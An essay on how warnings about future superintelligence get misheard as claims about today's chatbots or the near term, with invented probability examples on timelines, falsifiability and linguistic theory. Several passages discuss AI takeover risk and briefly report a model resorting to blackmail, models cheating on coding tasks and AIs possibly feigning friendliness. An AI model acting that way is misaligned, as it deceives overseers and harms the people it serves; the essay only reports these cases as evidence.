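# How warnings about future AI come to be heard as claims about today's products

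## What a warning about future AI says, and three ways it gets changed

For decades a small group of researchers has warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could become capable enough to escape human control and cause a catastrophe, in the worst case killing everyone. Most of them have had in mind machines that nobody has built, but many people who hear the warning think of something they already use. On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky begin their answer to *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* with "No." They are worried about advances still to come, and they write that "we don't know when" those will happen. Their worry also predates ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched in November 2022. Yudkowsky has worked on the problem since 2001 and Soares since 2013.

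The mix-up is easy to understand, because the two men do connect chatbots with the danger. They describe chatbots as a stop on the way to the much more capable systems that the leading companies say they want to build. They see no barrier in principle to a breakthrough tomorrow, though they think it could also be a decade away. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host asked Soares why the mostly helpful behaviour of ChatGPT and its rival Claude should not give people hope. Soares answered that an AI which mostly does what people want now might stop doing so if it got smarter. He was treating today's products as weak evidence about the later system he fears.

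### Four terms

A large language model is a program that a developer trains on enormous amounts of text until it can write prose and answer questions. ChatGPT is built on this technology, but it is not the only kind of AI, as Edesess (2026) points out in *Profound confusion vexes AI 'doomers'*.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary widely. In the Obsolete newsletter piece *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the journalist Garrison Lovely calls AGI "a slippery concept" and says it is usually understood as technology that can do whatever humans can do, and better. An older survey of leading AI scientists used a lower bar, asking about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical human.

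Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) summarises that older survey. The scientists surveyed strongly expected human-level AI this century but found it very difficult to say when. They expected superintelligence to follow within a few decades.

Many people now expect a much shorter gap because AI could improve itself. If AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, each generation can speed up work on the next. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, or an "intelligence explosion" when it happens very fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines one threshold on this path, the "superhuman AI researcher". A company has reached it when it would rather fire all its human researchers and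 rely on AI ones than keep the best human researchers in the world with no AI.

### The five elements

A complete warning has five parts: which system it concerns, what could happen, under what condition, how likely it is, and by when. People who warn in public often give only two or three.

The system matters because "AI" can mean anything from a chatbot to a machine that could outthink a government, and the event matters because "catastrophe" can also mean many things. In November 2026, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris estimated a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended) would end normal life for his readers within a year. Wennerberg (2026) quotes the passage at length in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. The event Shlegeris describes includes war and other collateral damage as well as death and enslavement,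 so "a 20% chance that we are all dead in a year" would misquote him.

The system and the event together make up the threat claim, which is about what would happen if someone built a certain kind of AI. The condition usually concerns what people do first, such as whether developers slow down or learn to control such a system before they build it. People who give these warnings tend to care most about the condition, because they hope to change it.

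Probability is where speakers and listeners most easily talk past each other, because two different numbers go by the name of "the risk". One is the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that somebody has built the system. The other is the probability of catastrophe by some date, which also depends on whether the system arrives by then. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave figures from which a listener can work out both. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers go full speed ahead. He also gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within that year if development does not slow. Suppose that only a superintelligence could carry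 out the takeover. Then the risk in a year in which one arrives is above 30%, because one third of 30% is 10%. A listener who has only the 10% can't tell whether Christiano thinks superintelligence unlikely to come soon or fairly safe once it comes. (He thinks neither.)

The fifth element is the date, which can refer to different events. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes six in *Quickly, There's No Time*: the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, some impact in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, the moment AI takes over AI research, a visible takeover, and the death of every person. In this field a "timeline" normally means a person's estimate of the first of these, when a certain kind of AI will arrive, and it is best given as probabilities over years. When Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027,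 they are estimating when that system will arrive. They think a very bad outcome could follow, but they have not forecast that everyone dies in 2027.

Christiano's statement has all the elements, but some warnings leave some out. The protest group Stop AI has carried posters that read "AI WILL KILL US ALL", and Wennerberg credits the group with at least making the point clearly. The posters are clear about the event, but they don't specify which AI or when. A passer-by who has used only one AI system will take "AI" to mean that one, and will probably assume the poster is about the present. The title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book does better, because "if anyone builds it" implies that nobody has built it yet.

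| Element | Stop AI's poster | Title of the 2025 book | Christiano, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system | "AI" | "It", something not yet built | Superintelligence |
| What event | Everyone dies | Everyone dies | AI takes over |
| On what condition | None | Someone builds it | Depends on whether developers slow down |
| How probable | Certain | Certain, once someone has built it | About 10%, significantly more at full speed |
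| By when | No date | No date | Within a year |

A warning about future AI may leave out a date on purpose. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement doesn't say when superintelligence might arrive, so people who disagree about timelines can all sign it, but each reader is left to assume a date.

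### Three changes

This report covers three ways listeners change a warning. In the product reading, they hear a claim about a product on sale now, or its next version, rather than about a future system. In the near-term reading, they hear a warning with a distant or unstated date as a claim about the next few months or years. In the marketing reading, they hear the warning as an advertisement for the power of a company's technology.

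A listener can make any one of these changes without the others, and the changes are not always mistakes. An engineer at an AI company might tell her neighbours that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people before learning to control it, it could kill everyone, and that she has no idea when that might be. One neighbour, who uses her company's chatbot for recipes, concludes that the chatbot is the danger and that it will turn on its users in thirty years, when hospitals and power stations all run on it. He has the wrong system, but he has not moved the date closer and he doesn't doubt her sincerity. A second neighbour pictures a secret machine unlike any chatbot and is wrong only about the date, because she expects it by Christmas. A third understands that the engineer means a new kind of system, perhaps forty years off, but assumes she gives the warning to attract investors to the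 company that will own it.

In real cases, these readings tend to occur together. The next version of a chatbot is usually months away, so a reader who takes a warning about a future system to be about the chatbot also takes it to be about the near future.

Real cases are less clear-cut. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, published on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith set out to rebut "LLM doomerism" (LLM is short for large language model). He conceded that very few people believe chatbots will kill everyone, and added that those people had been worrying about AI for many years. Some had been worrying since long before such chatbots existed, which suggests that chatbots were never what worried them. Edesess goes further and presents the "doomers" as a group that arose in response to worrying results from chatbots, but Soares and Yudkowsky, at least, were worried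 before those results appeared.

When the warning is read as a claim about today's products, the facts about current systems are fairly reassuring. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown, among other things. Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. None of this settles what a later system would do, which was the subject of the warning.

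A mild example of the near-term reading comes from American public radio. In September 2025 the NPR reporter Martin Kaste asked Soares whether everything around them would really go away "in a few years". According to the transcript on The Public's Radio's site, Soares replied that he couldn't say when: "could be a couple of years, could be a dozen years". Both that site and Kaste (2025) carry the story under the headline *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. A couple of years is within Soares's range, and a photo caption with the story has him warning that time is running out, but the headline omits the far end of the range and his statement "I can't tell you when".

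David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, complained to Lovely that people assume he expects dangerous systems soon, or that he thinks language models will lead to AGI. Lovely interviewed him for "The AI doomers feel undeterred", which MIT Technology Review published in December 2025. The first assumption is the near-term reading. The second resembles the product reading, since these listeners accept that he means a future system but assume it must be a descendant of the chatbot they know. Some of the 20 people Lovely interviewed were eager to correct such misconceptions. He writes in Obsolete that critics routinely mock them for predicting that AGI is around the corner, while they hold that this was never essential to their case. Stuart Russell of Berkeley told him that it "isn't about imminence".

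Checking the marketing reading requires evidence about the speaker's motives and interests, whereas the other two can be checked from her words alone, which show whether she meant a chatbot or named a year. Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that serves to hype the companies' products, and Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, makes a similar argument. People can also doubt the warnings without reading them as marketing. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, says of the insiders' warnings that "this isn't just marketing hype", and that these people believe what they are saying but nobody else is obliged to believe it.

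### When "soon" is what the speaker said

The near-term reading is sometimes right, but about ten years ago it was usually an error. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, which cites a poll from a 2015 conference, lists as a myth the idea that people who worry about AI think it is only a few years away. It explains that most people on record as worrying guessed that superhuman AI was at least decades away. Even in late 2025, most of Lovely's interviewees told him their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year.

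Some warnings from 2026 are about the next few years. Christiano told Patel that a hypothetical future risk had become a severe one "even over the next 6-12 months". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano spoke as a private citizen, and that in a lecture in Toronto a week earlier he had called a takeover a high risk within three years. Lifland and colleagues all expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz puts the chance of that at somewhat under 50%, and considers it possible, though unlikely, that humanity will lose control of its future during 2027. The headline of Overton's *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears* (2026) quotes the words "by the end of the decade" from a September warning.

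These statements are about the near future, and telling a listener that AI safety people never meant that would misreport them. When a warning is about the next year, even hearing it as a claim about today's products is close to correct, since a system that arrives within a year may be only a version or two beyond what is on sale. The listener can still get other parts of the warning wrong. "Christiano says AI will take over next year" has the right date but is false, because a 10% risk over a year leaves a 90% chance of no takeover in that year.

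The near-term reading therefore has to be checked for each speaker, sometimes within a single conversation. Eleven days after the Christiano interview, the same podcast hosted two forecasters together, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil gives full automation an even chance of arriving by 2040. The claim that AI researchers expect superintelligence next year would be accurate for Kokotajlo but not for Erdil.

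## The logic: what a date adds to a threat, and what a missed date refutes

Kokotajlo and Erdil could swap timelines tomorrow without either man changing his mind about how dangerous a superintelligence would be. A figure such as "a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2036" combines a timeline with a conditional risk. To work it out, take each year up to 2036, multiply the probability that the system first arrives in that year by the conditional risk for a system arriving then, and add up the results:

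P(catastrophe by year T) = the sum, over all years t up to T, of P(arrival in t) × P(catastrophe | arrival in t)

Here P means "the probability of" and the vertical bar means "given". For simplicity, the formula puts any harm at the moment of arrival, though a real system might run for years before it caused a catastrophe.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster thinks the system is 20% likely to arrive by the end of 2030, 50% likely by 2036 and 80% likely by 2050. She puts the conditional risk at 20% whenever the system arrives.

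| By the end of | System has arrived | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, once 2030 has passed without arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| 2036 | 50% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 2050 | 80% | 16% | 15% |

A hundred imaginary futures make the last column easier to follow. The system arrives by 2030 in 20 of them, so if it hasn't arrived when 2030 ends, the forecaster can rule those out. It arrives by 2036 in 30 of the remaining 80, or 37.5%, and a fifth of that is 7.5%. It arrives by 2050 in 60 of the 80, or 75%, and a fifth of that is 15%.

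The missed date lowers her estimate of the risk through 2050 from 16% to 15%. Her conditional risk is still 20%, because nobody has built the system and so nothing has tested that figure. The risk for the years 2031 to 2036 has gone up from 6% to 7.5%, since she now knows that the system did not come earlier.

She gave 2030 a one in five chance, so she expected the year to pass uneventfully. A neighbour who heard only the date might still conclude in January 2031 that the whole worry was nonsense.

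### The most likely year and the median

Many forecasters give a single year when asked for their timeline, and it matters which year they mean. These figures are also invented:

| Year | Arrival in that year | Arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 15% | 23% |
| 2028 | 12% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |

The other 47% covers every later year, plus the chance that the system never comes. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%. Someone with these beliefs can truthfully say both that 2027 is the most likely year and that there is a 77% chance of reaching 2028 without the system. The two dates differ because the system can't arrive earlier than today but could arrive much later, which gives the distribution a long tail on one side.

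Real forecasts have the same shape. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces one of Kokotajlo's forecasts for when an AI will at least match the best human experts at virtually every mental task. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year, but he gave only a 27% chance that such an AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

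Which date is "most likely" also depends on the length of the periods being compared. When Ord divides the same forecast by American presidential terms, the next term is the most likely, at 35%. The current term gets 28%, even though it contains the most likely year.

Ord thinks no single number can sum up a forecast like this. If Kokotajlo said "four years", almost everyone would hear something like "between three and five". Ord says most people also treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He suspects that much of the apparent disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. For example, if one person says the world could change within a few years and another says 10 to 20 years is more likely, both are right on Ord's own forecast, which has a median of 2038.

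Journalists have made this mistake too. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026 by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, says that several newspapers compared the group's old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo had moved his median later, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030, but part of the delay the newspapers reported came from switching between the two statistics.

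### What a missed date counts against

A missed date counts more against a forecaster the more confident she was. Suppose two forecasters seem equally trustworthy, and one gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2030 while the other gives 20%. If 2030 passes without arrival, that outcome is one the first thought 10% likely and the second 80% likely. A listener should then find the second forecaster eight times as credible as the first, at least about timelines.

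Some forecasts could fail badly in this way. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in early 2025 that AI systems would "almost certainly" amount to a country's worth of geniuses by 2030, as Forethought quotes him. If 2031 begins without anything of the kind, he will have been wrong about something he was nearly sure of. His error would still be very little evidence about whether such systems would be dangerous, because he was forecasting what they would be able to do and when.

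A forecast's assumptions also matter. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments deliberately slow development next year and the system arrives in 2033, the forecast has not failed. This is a sensible way to forecast, though it gives forecasters a ready excuse for a missed date. Listeners can at least check whether the slowdown happened.

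When a forecaster's date keeps moving back, simple arithmetic can account for some of the movement. In the first example the median was 2036, but once 2030 has passed without the system arriving, the chance of arrival by 2036 is only 37.5%. The median therefore has to move later, even though the forecaster has learned only that the system isn't here yet. Slow progress can also leave her less certain than before. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project explained to a reader that if timelines turn out longer, the uncertainty spreads over more years.

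Kokotajlo's own forecasts, compiled by the AI Futures Project, have moved both earlier and later. His median for AGI (here, the expert-level AI of Ord's example) was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year and 2027 by the end of 2022. By January 2026 it had moved to the end of 2030. AGI was therefore about four and a half years away in December 2022 and nearly five years away in January 2026. A critic could fairly have called it a bad sign that the predicted date moved about a year later with each year that passed.

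But the forecasts then reversed direction again. In autumn 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration. Until then Kokotajlo, the most bullish of his group, had given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues call very unexpected, moved the whole group's forecasts to 2027. Anyone who had taken the delays in the forecasts from 2023 to 2025 as proof that the date would recede forever would have been wrong within the year.

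### When the date and the danger are connected

The first example assumed that the conditional risk is the same every year. That assumption makes the sums easy, but there are at least three reasons to doubt it.

Early arrival could be more dangerous, most obviously because it leaves less time to prepare. Suppose the conditional risk is 30% if the system arrives by 2030, 20% if it arrives between 2031 and 2036, and 10% if it arrives between 2037 and 2050. With the same arrival dates as before, the risk by 2050 starts at 15% and drops to 11.25% if 2030 passes without arrival. The missed date removes a quarter of the long-run risk, compared with a sixteenth in the original example. This is why someone who fears AI can be delighted to have been wrong about the date. "Thank God we have more time," the researcher Jeffrey Ladish told Lovely in late 2025, according to Obsolete.

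But the extra years only help if people use them. Ord points out that they could even do harm, because the people who warned about AI may by then look discredited to the public and so have less influence when the system arrives. In that case the conditional risk could rise with delay.

Soares and Yudkowsky's argument concerns AIs that companies train with methods resembling today's. If the dangerous system works on quite different principles, which becomes more likely the longer it takes to arrive, parts of the argument may no longer apply, and somebody would have to make the case again. Ord notes that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote, and that another nine years could bring similar changes, along with different leading companies and governments. He would bet that a system arriving by 2028 would come from a company recklessly setting off recursive self-improvement,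 but he thinks it's much harder to say for 2035. A new technical route could be safer or more dangerous, so a delay of this kind should make a listener less sure of the conditional risk but gives her no reason to raise or lower her estimate.

Finally, the same reasoning may support both the date and the danger, in which case a run of missed dates can weaken both. A researcher might believe that AI will soon improve itself at enormous speed, and conclude both that superintelligence will arrive within three years and that nobody will have time to notice and correct its faults. If ten years pass and self-improvement turns out to be slow, her timeline has failed and she has lost one of her reasons for expecting disaster. A colleague might reach the same three-year estimate by extrapolating from test scores, but fear AI because he thinks training produces aims that nobody intended. The missed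 date would discredit his extrapolation without weakening his reason for fear.

The acceleration that METR reported brings the date closer and also gives some support to the part of the threat claim that depends on rapid self-improvement. So when a forecast fails, it is useful to ask which of its assumptions failed and whether the threat claim needed them.

### Russell's asteroid and the lead time

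People who warn about AI often say that the date matters less than listeners suppose. Russell told Lovely for the MIT Technology Review article that if astronomers knew an asteroid would hit the Earth in 2067, nobody would put off thinking about it until the last minute. He had made the same point in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In it, as TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts, an alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

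The argument depends on the lead time, which is how long preparation would take from its start. A danger forty years off is more urgent than one five years off if the first takes forty years to prepare for and the second takes a month. Krueger estimated in the same article that international coordination on AI needs decades. If it takes, say, 25 years and starts in 2026, it will be ready in 2051, so someone who expects the system in 2050 has no time to spare.

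An uncertain date strengthens the case for starting early. Suppose that in the first invented example, with its constant 20% conditional risk, ten years of preparation would cut that risk to 5%. If the work starts in 2026, it ends in 2036. The 50% probability that falls before then still carries the 20% risk, but the 30% that falls between 2037 and 2050 carries only 5%, so the risk of catastrophe by 2050 drops from 16% to 11.5%. If the work starts in 2040, it ends in 2050 and the risk stays at 16%.

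Waiting until the date becomes clearer is also unlikely to help. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are about to happen, and by then only crude emergency measures will be left. He compares a government that picks whichever timeline it finds convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as if it won't.

People with very different timelines accept some version of this. Ord, drawing on an essay by former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT "short timelines" meant something like 10 to 20 years, and that people who held them thought work should begin at once because preparation could take so long. Toner told Lovely that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on it. Marcus attacks predictions of imminent AGI in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled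 humanity*, but still concludes that even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot".

The lead-time argument assumes that the threat is credible. Nobody doubts that a large asteroid would be a disaster, but people often dispute the claim that AI is a threat. Russell's comparison shows that a distant date is a poor reason to ignore a credible threat, but a listener who thinks superintelligence would be harmless can accept that and still see no reason to worry about AI.

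There also has to be something useful to do now. Some technical safety research does seem impossible before anyone knows how the machine will work. Other measures may help only for a while. US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could slow Chinese AI for a few years, but Ord thinks that by 2035 they may have backfired by pushing China to build a strong chip industry of its own. Other kinds of preparation depend much less on technical details, probably including treaties and trained inspectors. Another example is AI governance. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field by that name, and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek them out.

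A project can be worth starting even if it might finish too late. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from the first plan to having a real effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were wrong) arriving in that time at about one in five. The risk of being overtaken therefore reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

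The last requirement is that starting early should not do too much harm, which depends on what the preparation is. Paying a few hundred more researchers is cheap, even if the threat turns out to be imaginary. A ban on developing superintelligence, which Soares and Yudkowsky want, could delay medicines and much else, so justifying it takes a much stronger claim about the threat. Alarm may also do harm. Marcus argues that the "doomer" campaign has mainly made AI companies far more powerful than they deserve to be. But his objection is to saying that AGI is close, and he wants society to work much harder on AI safety.

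### Can an undated threat be tested?

Astronomers who predict an impact in 2067 can also say where the asteroid will be next month, and anyone with a good telescope can check. Critics complain that warnings about AI can't be checked this way. The simplest version of the complaint is that a warning without a date can never be proved wrong, because whoever gave it can always say "not yet".

A bare prediction with no date cannot be refuted by waiting. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, and "superintelligence will kill everyone some day" rules out nothing that anyone could see by any particular date. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no date either, but a world where a superintelligence exists and people carry on with their lives would refute it. However, the only direct way to test the claim is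 to build a superintelligence.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a more careful version of the objection. They ask Soares and Yudkowsky for a theory with testable predictions about systems earlier than superintelligence, and they call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. In their view, Soares and Yudkowsky failed to foresee that language models would be easy to make friendly, and then said afterwards that this had always been compatible with their theory.

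A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that if a danger follows logically from what a future system would be like, it is silly to reply that nobody has seen it yet. That is fair, but such an argument is only as good as its premises, and premises about how machines behave usually need evidence from machines.

The better answer is that people can test many of the premises separately. In a discussion of *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a defender of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* pointed to a report by Joseph Carlsmith that lays out the case for AI risk as a list of explicit premises. The same defender conceded that Bostrom's book would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true. Some premises are much easier to test than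 others:

- How fast AI is improving. This is the most testable part, and it belongs mainly to the timeline. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario "AI 2027", and later revised this to about 75%. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple model that anyone can check as it goes along. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers at the leading companies twice as fast at coding. The model assumes that the extra speed (the multiple minus one) doubles every five months, and that at about 20 times normal speed a company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI. On these figures the multiple should reach 3 after five months, 5 after ten, and 20 after about 21.
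- Whether training gives AIs aims that their developers did not intend. Researchers can study this in today's models, and the dispute is mostly about how to read the results. Soares and Yudkowsky list cases such as a model that resorted to blackmail and models that cheated on coding tasks, and they attribute these to "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is rare and all too human. Another commenter on the forum thought this missed the point, since a human being who became superintelligent could be very dangerous too.
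- Whether developers will see the danger coming in time to correct it. Soares and Yudkowsky think there will be only one try, because a system that is strong enough to kill everyone can't serve as a trial run. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs can resist control in some situations but not in others, rather as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. People will be able to observe whether capabilities pass through such a period. It's harder to tell whether good behaviour in that period is genuine, because a system that was waiting for its chance would behave well too.
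- Whether a superintelligence with the wrong aims would defeat humanity. Nobody can test this safely. Experiments with weaker systems and comparisons with other contests may shift a person's estimate, but they can't settle the matter.

The charge of unfalsifiability has most force against the idea that AIs may only be pretending to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this worry to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. Soares and Yudkowsky answer that developers train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendly talk is weak evidence about what is going on inside. They have a point, but by the rules of probability, if seeing an AI misbehave makes their theory more likely, then looking for misbehaviour and not finding it must make the theory less likely, even if only slightly. So if they count the blackmail in their favour, they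 must also give some weight to the millions of uneventful conversations.

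## Theories of language and judgment that would explain the change

The sentence "AI could kill everyone" doesn't specify which AI or when, so listeners have to fill in both. Suppose a researcher says it on the morning news. He means a superintelligence that nobody has built, and he has no idea when somebody might. One listener thinks he means that ChatGPT is about to turn against its users.

The listener may have misunderstood what the researcher said, or she may have understood him and then misjudged how near or likely the danger is. Asking her to repeat the warning would show which. If she answers "He said ChatGPT is going to kill us", she misunderstood. A listener who answers "He said some future AI might kill us, and he doesn't know when" understood him, but might still feel that the danger must be coming soon, or dismiss it because her chatbot can't even plan a holiday.

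Theories of language mainly explain how listeners misunderstand a warning, and theories of judgment mainly explain what happens after they have understood it. Philosophers and psychologists developed both for other purposes, and none of the original studies used a warning about AI. Their examples include petrol stations, stag beetles and household chores, so applying the theories to AI warnings is an extrapolation.

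### Why is he telling me this now?

People often mean more than they literally say. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners work out the rest. They assume that the speaker is cooperating, which includes giving as much information as they need, having evidence for it, being clear and staying relevant. If the speaker's literal words would not be cooperative, listeners look for something the speaker could have meant that would be.

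In one of Grice's examples, a man standing beside his car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said the garage is open. But his answer would be irrelevant if he thought the garage was shut, so the driver concludes that it is open, or at least may be. Grice called an unstated message of this kind a conversational implicature.

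The radio listener can reason in much the same way:

1. The researcher said that AI could kill everyone, and he chose to say it on this morning's news.
2. He is presumably telling people something they need to know now.
3. Nobody needs to know now about a danger that is forty years away.
4. So he must think the danger is close, and he has done nothing to stop people from concluding that.

This reasoning produces the near-term reading. If the presenter had just introduced an item about a new version of ChatGPT, similar reasoning would produce the product reading, because a remark about any other kind of AI would seem to change the subject. A listener who knows that the speaker works for an AI company may decide instead that he is speaking because he has something to sell.

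The weak point is the third step, which leaves out lead time. A listener who has never thought about how long the preparation would take has no reason to question that step.

Grice's theory can also lead her to the opposite conclusion. In another of his examples, someone planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is too vague to plan with, so Grice concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town, since a cooperative speaker who knew it would have named it. By the same reasoning, a listener who wants a date and hears none should conclude, correctly, that the researcher doesn't know it.

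What someone concludes from an undated warning may depend on whether anyone has asked about timing. If an interviewer asks when and the researcher answers vaguely, the researcher seems not to know. A passer-by reading a poster has less reason to notice that the date is missing, because nobody has asked for one. Grice accepted that when several explanations would make a remark cooperative, what the speaker implied could be indeterminate. He also admitted finding it very hard to say what counts as relevant. His theory is therefore better at explaining why someone took a warning to be about the near term than at predicting who will.

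The implicature account clearly predicts that a few added words should remove the near-term reading, because a speaker can cancel an implicature. The passer-by could add "but it may be shut" without contradicting himself, and the researcher could add "though perhaps not for decades". Soares added words like these in his NPR interview, and the headline did not reflect them. But headline writers have little space and want readers, so the case is poor evidence about people who hear the extra words.

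### Which "AI"?

The listener also has to decide what "AI" refers to. Linguists have studied a similar problem in generic sentences, which make a general claim about a kind of thing without a word such as "all" or "most". For example, people accept the generic "Birds fly" although penguins can't. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) describes a popular account on which a generic is about all the normal or relevant members of the kind. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* (2025) discusses the harder case of "Birds lay eggs", which most people consider true although male birds lay none. On this account, the sentence is about mature females only.

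If listeners restrict "AI" to the normal or relevant kind, many of them will take the word to mean a chatbot, because that is the AI they use, while the researcher means superintelligence, because he thinks about it all day. Neither is misusing the word. This would explain the product reading without assuming that listeners reason about why the researcher chose to speak.

The comparison with birds also shows why the mistake is avoidable. People know which birds are relevant because they know that only mature females lay eggs. A listener could use "kill everyone" in the same way. A recipe program plainly can't kill everyone, so she might conclude that the researcher means another kind of AI. But she can only do this if she knows that another kind is under discussion, and many people haven't heard of superintelligence. Mirabile and colleagues object that the account never explains independently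 what makes a member of a kind normal or relevant. A researcher would need to know this about "AI" to predict the misreading.

Experiments on generics may also help explain the change. They found that people need little evidence to accept a generic but conclude a great deal from it. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) ran four experiments with invented animals, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. When told that only 10% or 30% of "lorches" had purple feathers, participants often still accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" as true. When instead given that sentence and asked to estimate how many lorches had purple feathers, they said nearly all of them. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, note that this asymmetry might help explain how people come to accept stereotypes.

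It might also explain how two honest people end up with different beliefs about AI. The researcher is willing to say "AI is deadly" because one possible kind of AI would be. The listener trusts him and concludes that nearly all AI is deadly, including the program on her phone.

Danger could widen the gap, because people seem especially ready to accept generics about harmful things. For example, they accept "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although only about 1% of mosquitoes do. One explanation, which *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (2026) calls the striking property hypothesis, is that failing to avoid something harmful is worse than avoiding something harmless. Cimpian and colleagues found support for this in their experiments with invented animals, but later experiments have found smaller effects.

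Mirabile and colleagues ran three such experiments, and the first two show how small the effect can be. In the first, 329 participants saw grids of animals from two Galápagos islands and rated whether they could assert generic sentences about them. Making a trait dangerous instead of harmless had about the same effect as raising its prevalence by 3 or 4 percentage points. In the second, 289 participants read, for instance, that 32% of the islands' stag beetles had a venomous sting that made human skin turn black and die, then rated whether they could assert "Galapagos stag beetles have a venom-filled sting." Even the largest possible increase in how dangerous a trait seemed added only about half a point on a seven-point scale.

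Some evidence even suggests that people conclude less from a generic when the trait it describes is dangerous. According to Mirabile and colleagues, Cella's group found that people who heard a generic about a human group inferred that fewer members had the trait if it was striking. Another team found that children and adults were less willing to expect a striking trait in a new member of a kind. If the same is true of AI, a listener would be less ready to expect danger from her own chatbot after hearing "AI is deadly" than to expect long answers from it after hearing "AI is long-winded."

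"AI could kill everyone" also differs from these sentences because it contains "could". In *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how people interpret scientific conclusions, participants thought generics applied more widely than claims with a hedge such as "might". So "could" probably makes the warning sound less sweeping, but it doesn't specify which AI the researcher means.

### Answering an easier question

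A listener can understand that a researcher is warning about a future system and still judge the warning by the chatbot she uses today. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed that people who face a difficult question often answer an easier one instead, usually without noticing. They called this attribute substitution. It is most likely when the property being judged is hard to assess, a related property comes to mind easily, and more careful thinking doesn't correct the first answer.

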